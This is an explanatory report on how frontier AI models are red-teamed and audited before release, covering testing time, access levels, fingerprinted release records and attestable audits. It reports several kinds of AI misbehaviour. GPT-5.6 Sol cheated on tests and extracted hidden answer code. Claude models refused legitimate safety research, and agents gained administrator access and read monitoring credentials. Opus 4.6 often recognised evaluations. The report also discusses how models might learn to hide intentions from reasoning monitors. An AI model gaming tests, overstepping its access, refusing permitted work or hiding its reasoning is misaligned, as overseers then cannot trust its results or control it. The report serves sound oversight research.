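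Gujarat's repeat visits suggest a partial remedy. A second organisation, based outside the company, could rerun a random fifth of the embedded team's tests. It would need access for days instead of months, and the embedded team would know that someone might catch an overly generous result.

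## What can red-team testing before release establish?

Even an evaluator whom nobody can silence needs a test that finds the problem. The direct check in the invented example passed only 10% of unready systems, but a real test's pass rate for such systems depends heavily on how the testers work.

### How a test runs

Testers start with a threat model, an account of who or what might cause a particular harm and how. According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR's August 2025 evaluation used three threat models: automation of AI research, "rogue replication" (a model copying itself and running without permission) and strategic sabotage.

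The testers and the developer then agree on what access the testers will have. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, a connection that lets software send requests to a model. OpenAI provided the final version, another version that METR calls "railfree", and the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk.

Red-team results depend on elicitation, the attempt to draw out everything the model can do. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In one automated test of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic more than doubled the model's performance by replacing its standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) with an experimental one.

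METR often summarizes a model's attempts as a 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR estimates this from more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. When testers attack safeguards instead, the most useful figure may be how long they took to get through.

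Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle in which testers report what they found, the developer fixes what it can, and someone tests again. Until someone retests a fix, anyone relying on it has only the developer's assurance that it works.

### What a clean result means

A red team that gets past a safeguard shows that the version it attacked had a weakness, even if many other attacks failed, but a team that doesn't get past shows only that it couldn't find a way with the access and time it had. Similarly, a model may fail a capability test only because the testers didn't elicit its full ability. Capability tests can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) expect that evaluators with more time and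 context would miss fewer dangers and overestimate them less often.

A clean result is still evidence, and it is stronger the longer the testers have looked. Suppose a safeguard has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw, and a tester needs ten working days on average to find it, with the same chance of success at every moment. The last column of the table assumes that the tester's methods could never find a quarter of flaws.

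| Length of test, with nothing found | Chance of a flaw, if the tester could find any flaw | Chance of a flaw, if a quarter are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 50% | 50% |
| 4 days | 40% | 43% |
| 10 days | 27% | 34% |
| 20 days | 12% | 26% |
| No time limit | 0% | 20% |

The table uses invented rates and real testing windows. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra, METR had ten with Claude Opus 5.5, and the EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 as appropriate for most evaluations. Extra time helps a lot in the middle column. In the last column, it can't bring the chance below 20%, and the tester would need deeper access or new methods to lower it further.

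### One week for GPT-4o

The best-known case of rushed testing is from spring 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4o, the company's first big chance to apply its new preparedness procedure. According to a Washington Post story reprinted in the Sun Journal, some safety staff felt pressured to hurry the tests to meet a May launch date. One of the story's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process." The story also reports that OpenAI sent out invitations to a launch party before testing began, and that testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

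A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, told the paper that a week had been enough for the tests, but accepted that the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed beforehand and had human evaluators ready in several cities. It had also agreed a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features for more safety work.

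The fallback plan was a good idea because a manager can respond to a bad result much more easily by launching a slightly older model than by cancelling the launch. But the plan could help only if the testers found a problem, which a short test makes less likely. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results, so the deadline limited the time for review as well as testing.

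The preparedness team member said that afterwards the staff told themselves, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

### Days or weeks

Outside evaluators have often had no more time to test a model than OpenAI's own staff had in 2024. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6 for sabotage over three working days. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 working days.

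Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and that he expects the time shortage to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the shortage on the companies' bargaining power and called for laws that set how extensive outside evaluations must be.

Evaluators who get three weeks or less to test a model mostly use the tools and public benchmarks they already have. They rarely have time to design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model or rerun tests that went wrong. This is a particular problem when the model has new abilities, because existing tests may not cover them.

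For a longer testing window, the developer has to assign staff to supervise the evaluators and may have to delay the release. It may also keep changing the model, so that evaluators spend 20 days testing a version that differs from the released one. Evaluators could reduce this problem by building their tests on an earlier version and saving the last few days for the final one. OpenAI's rehearsals for GPT-4o followed roughly this pattern.

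### What each level of access can rule out

Charnock and colleagues sort outside access into three levels. At each successive level, testers can do more to the model and the developer tells them more about it.

| Level | What testers can do | What a clean result helps to rule out | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box | Send requests and read the answers and written reasoning, including from versions without refusals or filters | Obvious dangerous abilities and easy ways around safeguards | Abilities that only further training brings out; many backdoors |
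| AL2: grey-box | Also train the model on their own data, see the probability it gives each possible next word, and see how safety filters respond | Dangerous abilities that modest retraining would bring out | Behaviour that shows up only in the model's internal workings |
| AL3: white-box | Also read and alter the model's internal signals, inspect its filters directly and see full internal test reports | Some hidden behaviours and deliberate underperformance | Anything that current tools for studying a model's internals can't detect |

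Black-box testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the requests a model might receive. Testers could miss a backdoor, for example, which is a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves and might respond only to one exact phrase. Retraining the model during testing also matters, because if a developer lets customers train it on their own data, a test of the original version may badly understate what those customers could get it to do.

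Information also affects what testers can conclude. If a model doesn't answer a dangerous question, an evaluator who hasn't seen its standing instructions may be unable to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or was instructed to refuse. But more information can't fully replace deeper access. Charnock and colleagues think some backdoors would be very hard to find from the outside, even with the whole training dataset.

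Deeper access makes developers worry more about leaks. Someone who can see a model's internal signals may be able to work out its design or recover some of its weights, and a list of successful attacks would be valuable to criminals. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can do much of this work through an API, without the model leaving the developer's servers. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers now. They call AL3 experimental because they found no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

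### When the model's behaviour spoils the test

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up, and more time and access would not have solved this problem for METR. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task didn't allow. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because some of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

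METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That is a reasonable way to reach a judgement, but it means the independent evaluation relied partly on the developer's own figures. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI had a legal right to block some of its conclusions.

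METR also found the model's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. The cheating was fairly open, and OpenAI had caught and shared other incidents, which suggests that it would also notice something worse. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a test before release can't establish whether such models behave better or hide their misbehaviour, because telling the difference requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

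A different problem arose with Claude Opus 4.6, which could often recognise a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of hidden or harmful goals, received early versions on 24 and 26 January 2026. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model frequently mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic's system card includes a statement, co-written by Apollo, that the testing should not count as evidence "for or against the alignment" of the model.

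The UK AI Security Institute published findings on Opus 4.6 and reported no sabotage of research in its tests. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when the institute showed the model two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, up from 72%. When asked about a single interaction, it recognised an evaluation 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%. Anyone who counted only the mentions would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was worse at recognising tests.

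Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage research if it expected to get away with it, and that a test catches 90% of such models when they don't recognise that they are being tested, but none when they do. If they never recognise the test, a clean result cuts the chance from 10% to about 1%. If they recognise it nine times out of ten, a clean result cuts the chance only to about 9%. Apollo's decision makes sense for a tester who suspects that the second case is close to the truth. The institute's approach is also defensible, because it published its result with a warning that the model might behave differently outside a test.

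Anthropic tried to get around the problem of models recognising tests by suppressing the internal signals linked to that recognition and then repeating some of its evaluations. This requires access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator with only API access couldn't do the same.

Anthropic also acknowledged that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested Opus 4.6. A model with dangerous goals could in theory have tampered with its own results. Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk, partly because it had found no sign of such goals. But that evidence came from the same evaluation effort, so it would be better to use a different model for debugging.

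Besides citing tests, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 argued that the very similar Opus 4.5 had been in wide use without warning signs, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's investigations. Anthropic wrote that none of these arguments was sufficient by itself. METR (2026) reviewed the report in March and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because they had missed some minor misbehaviour and the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened them. Using several kinds of evidence seems right when each is weak, but the argument from past models will fail the first time a new model differs a lot from the last one.

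Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the settings tested. He also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when today's models game a task, they aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. The title of a November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describes the trend in capability testing: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

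### Tests that led to repairs

Red-team testing that finds a flaw is valuable even if the testers missed others. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute attacked the model's safeguards against cyber misuse. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many different requests. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had identified, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over several steps.

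OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check the final version because of what The Decoder describes as a configuration issue. OpenAI said its own external red-teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public was left with only OpenAI's word.

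That is a fair description of the evidence about the repair. The safeguards may well have been much stronger at launch, and the institute deserves credit for that. But the team that got past them in six hours was probably the best available judge of whether the repair worked. If the configuration problem could have been fixed in a few days, waiting for a retest would have done little harm compared with releasing a model whose safeguards still failed.

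The institute did get to retest a less dangerous fault. In an earlier audit, it had noticed Claude models refusing to help with legitimate AI safety research. It found that Opus 4.6 refused 26% of such tasks, down from 60% for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's own tests also found an improvement. The same comparison would be harder for sabotage, because refusals are easy to count and a model has no obvious reason to hide them.

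### What "tested before release" should say

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced that external evaluators, including METR, had tested the new model before release. The evaluation METR (2026) describes was much narrower, with ten business days of API access and five tasks for the capability tests. METR asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It called the evaluation preliminary, did not try to verify whether the model crossed any of Anthropic's risk thresholds, and did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

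Anthropic wrote in the system card that its internal measures showed no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. Someone who read only the launch post might reasonably have assumed that METR had also checked whether the model was safe to use.

METR's longer study at Anthropic, which Infobae reports ran from 12 August to 29 October, did find that the pace had roughly doubled. The September finding may still have been right, because the longer study covered a later date and included unreleased models. But METR also had data on training and computing power, and interviews with staff, which testing a single model on five tasks could not have supplied.

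A decision-maker who reads only that a system was "red-teamed before release" can infer that someone attacked some version of it, but not what they found. A company could truthfully have written that Apollo tested Opus 4.6 before release, although Apollo says the testing is no evidence either way. It could also have written that the UK AI Security Institute red-teamed GPT-5.5, without mentioning that the institute got past the system's defenses and couldn't check the repair.

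A useful statement would name the testers, what they were looking for, and the time and access they had. It would also identify the version tested. The institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 and only later confirmed that its findings seemed to hold for the final one. OpenAI (2026) generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power per answer, but tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter. The statement should also include what the testers found, what the developer changed, and who retested it.

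Experts from the UK AI Security Institute found a universal way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards, and its own external testers reported that the known serious attacks no longer worked. The institute has not been able to test the final version. A manager who read this summary before launch would know that this test was missing and whom to ask for it.

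## Can records show that an approval matches the released system?

A manager may not be able to tell from a model's name whether users will get the version that the testers examined. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as several models behind one name, with a router that chooses which one answers each question. The company keeps training the router on signals from real use, and smaller models answer once a user reaches a usage limit. METR's evaluation of "GPT-5" covered only gpt-5-thinking, the model for harder problems. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, confirmed this in an online discussion and agreed that it would be good to specify this.

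### What the record must contain

An audit trail can identify a system by fingerprints instead of names. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and even a tiny change to the file gives a very different one. With SHA-256, a widely used formula, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The chance that two different files share a code by accident is about 1 in 10^77. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the code, so a developer can publish a secret model's fingerprint without revealing the model.

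To replace trust in a signature, the record needs more than the model's fingerprint.

| Entry | What to record | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fingerprints of all model files, including any router | Whether users get the tested model |
| Settings | Standing instructions, tools, filters and the level at which each filter blocks | Whether the safeguards are set as they were in the test |
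| Traffic paths | Every route into the model, and which safeguards run on each | Whether some users bypass a safeguard |
| Raw results | Every request, answer and score, including those from discarded tests | Whether the summary is fair |
| Dissent | Objections and doubts, in the objectors' own words | Whether the approver knew about them |
| Approval | The approver, the date, the approved use and the evidence seen | Who is responsible, and for what |
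| Expiry | An end date and the changes that void the approval | Whether the approval still applies |

Traffic paths need their own entry because a model's fingerprint can match while its filters are off, as they were for Anthropic's contractors.

Discarded tests belong in the record because the reasons for discarding them may be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports how well an automated monitor could spot misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. The monitor's scores fell substantially in two groups of tests. After reading samples by hand, OpenAI concluded that much of the fall probably came from faults in the tests, and it plans to leave both groups out of future cards until it has better versions. OpenAI may well be right, but readers can dispute its conclusion because it published the scores and its reasons.

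The expiry entry, which lists the changes that void an approval, is probably the hardest to write. If every change voids it, staff will spend much of their time retesting and soon look for ways around the rule. If only "major" changes void it, someone has to decide what counts as major close to the launch date. A developer could avoid both problems by agreeing before testing starts on which tests each kind of change requires. New model weights might require every test again, a new tool only the tests that involve tools, and a spelling correction in the standing instructions only a quick check. Using a standard model's results for its Pro version, as OpenAI has done, is a defensible rule, but writing it down beforehand would let others challenge it.

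The record also needs protection. Each new entry can include the fingerprint of the one before, so if someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint will no longer match the copy in the next. Someone who controls the whole log could still rewrite everything from that point on undetected, unless the developer regularly gives the latest fingerprint to an outsider. Records are weak evidence if the tested system can write to them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of the company's infrastructure and read its security monitoring tool's credentials.

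### A model altered after testing

In the earlier invented example, a chat assistant refuses 194 of 200 dangerous requests on 3 March, with web search off. On 9 March an engineer briefly retrains it to write shorter answers. On 12 March the product team turns on web search. The assistant keeps its name, and on 13 March a manager approves it based on the original report. Before launch, the release software compares fingerprints, shortened here to four characters.

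| Component | At the test | At release | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 7c41 | e90b | No |
| Standing instructions | b2d8 | b2d8 | Yes |
| Safety filter | 15fa | 15fa | Yes |
| Tool settings | 4e07 | a36c | No |

The software stops the launch, even if everyone has forgotten the two changes. But the comparison can't show whether either change matters, because a harmless change alters a fingerprint as much as a dangerous one does. So the testers repeat the 200 requests with web search on, and the assistant refuses only 176, or 88%. A drop that large would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. They then turn web search off and get 193 refusals, which suggests that the search tool caused the drop, not the retraining.

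Comparing fingerprints can show that an approval matches the released system only if the release fingerprint comes from the machines that will serve users. If someone copies it from the test report into the release form, the two fingerprints will match even if the released system differs from the tested one.

### METR's assurance checklist

A fingerprint identifies a finished model but does not show how the developer trained it, and training can affect how far a test result can be trusted. When METR tested gpt-5-thinking, an automated monitor read the model's reasoning in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). That finding is much less reassuring if training has taught the model to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning.

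METR therefore asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its assessment depended on. According to Sato, the public version of METR's report omits the checklist's specific wording, but OpenAI's system card summarises some of the answers. OpenAI asserted that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results.

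Such an answer from a developer can matter as much as whether a model recognises a test. Using that example's invented figures, a clean result lowers the chance of sandbagging from 10% to about 1% if the model's reasoning is candid, but only to about 9% if the model has learned to hide its intentions. If METR thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the developer's answer is wrong, the chance of sandbagging falls to about 3%. Reading more transcripts wouldn't help much, because the remaining doubt is mostly about the training.

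The checklist improved on a general assurance that the model is safe, because its answers were specific enough for someone to prove wrong later. METR also reported that the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes a similar checklist of ten main assumptions that METR sent to Anthropic. METR asked Anthropic to show the company's answers to its employees, which would let anyone who knew an answer was wrong object. It also sought interviews with employees who had not seen the answers. Such interviews are a good way to avoid judgements copied from the company, but METR had completed only one before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one employee is unlikely to know how every team trains its models.

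The completed checklist is still an attestation. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR states that it did not independently verify the company's assurances and assumed they were true. One of the assurances the report summarises is about the reasoning of GPT-5, not GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This is probably a copying error from the earlier report, but it leaves readers unsure which model OpenAI was vouching for.

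A company could sincerely confirm some of the answers without ever having looked for evidence. For example, "There is no known evidence" against a result describes only what staff know. METR could learn more by asking which records the company searched, when it searched them and what it found.

### Reasoning graded by accident

METR's follow-up questions to Anthropic showed how a sincere answer can be wrong. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

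This pressure can arise during reinforcement learning if the grader that scores the model's attempts, often another AI model, can read its private reasoning. The grader may give an attempt a lower score because the model wrote that it was going to cheat. The model may then learn to stop cheating, or it may keep cheating and learn only to leave the plan out of its reasoning.

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen this reasoning, also called chain of thought (CoT), during the training of some recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI found the mistake after building a system to detect it automatically and scanning past training runs. The review names two affected models, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The review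 doesn't name gpt-5-thinking or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so it is not evidence that the checklist answers about those models were false.

The discovery shows that outsiders can easily be too confident about a company's training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, published before OpenAI's disclosure, applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its training from affecting the reasoning. It also cited secondhand accounts that some OpenAI staff were putting a lot of effort into this. Those accounts were probably true, but only a search of the training records revealed that the effort had not succeeded.

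The same post describes a larger error at Anthropic, which exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 had affected fewer than one sample in 10,000. The post argues that inspecting 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have revealed the larger error to someone who knew what to look for. At a rate of 8%, about eight of those samples would be affected, but 100 samples are too few for rarer errors and would have less than a 1% chance of including one affected by the earlier error.

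| Error | Share of training affected | Chance that 100 random samples include a case | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | About 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | About 200 |
| Anthropic, earlier Opus 4.6 error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | At least 30,000 |

Software can search for the rare cases. Redwood suggests taking random attempts, changing only the written reasoning and checking whether the score changes by more than the grader's usual variation. If it does, the grader probably has access to the reasoning. Redwood estimates that Anthropic could have built a fairly reliable check on its training environments in a couple of person-weeks.

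Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI that the accidental grading probably did little harm. OpenAI's measure of how easily a monitor can interpret the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood's reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused about the models.

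The remaining concern is that the grading could suppress rare statements. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time, the model might learn to stop mentioning the wish while OpenAI's overall measure hardly changed. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this would be about 15 attempts in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the grading had suppressed concerning statements of this kind.

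OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of the post and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. But the size of the training run is commercially sensitive, and OpenAI based some of its statements on evidence it didn't share. Redwood concluded that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. The records corrected OpenAI's beliefs, but everyone else had to trust OpenAI's account of those records.

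### Proof that a test ran

For some claims, hardware can reduce the need for this trust. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a way to prove that a particular test ran on a particular model, even if the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed and encrypted part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. The method has four main steps:

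1. The sealed environment starts from published software. The hardware signs a fingerprint of that software with a secret key that nobody can extract, so both sides can check what is running.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test code and questions. Neither can see what the other sent.
3. The environment runs the test, then signs a statement that links the score to the fingerprints of the model, code and questions. It publishes this statement in a public log.
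4. When someone later uses the model in a sealed environment, the software checks that its fingerprint matches the one in the log and refuses to run if it doesn't. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the tested model and its score.

The last step would stop a developer from swapping models on purpose or deploying the wrong version by mistake. It would also help in a dispute. In the paper's example, a self-driving car company has to show in court that the model driving at the time of a crash was the one auditors had examined.

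Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, and ran three standard tests with 500 prompts each. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but that matches its figures for a conventional processor without the sealed environment. Adding the sealed environment roughly doubles the cost.

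A test of 10 million tokens would cost about $580 instead of $12, which is still little compared with the hundreds of thousands of dollars that even a limited audit may cost. Speed is a bigger problem. At the prototype's 1.84 tokens per second, one machine would need about 63 days, compared with 14 hours on the graphics processor. An auditor could split the test across many machines. But users who want proof that they are getting the tested model also need the sealed environment, where a 300-token answer would take nearly three minutes.

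The researchers expect that graphics processors with built-in support for sealed environments could reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal cost. But they note that this technology did not yet work across several processors at once, which the largest models require. Until it does, the method is better suited to small models than to the ones METR worries about.

Both sides must also trust the maker of the secure hardware, which was Amazon for the prototype. They could repeat the test on hardware from several makers, so that a forger would have to defeat every maker's hardware. But each extra maker adds another place where the model or the questions could leak.

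The prototype also shows how a valid proof can be misleading. The researchers compressed the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, although a difference in set-up may explain part of the gap. The method allows a developer to test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model came from the full one. That statement is true, but it doesn't show that the two models behave alike. A compressed model might fail to complete a dangerous task that the full model could manage.

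The hardware also cannot show whether the test was a good one. The signed result is just as valid if the auditor's questions are too easy, or if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves well. Keeping the questions secret prevents the developer from training the model on them, but it also prevents the public from judging their quality. In the proposed scheme, the auditor and a regulator agree on the questions beforehand, so the public has to rely on the auditor and regulator to choose them well.
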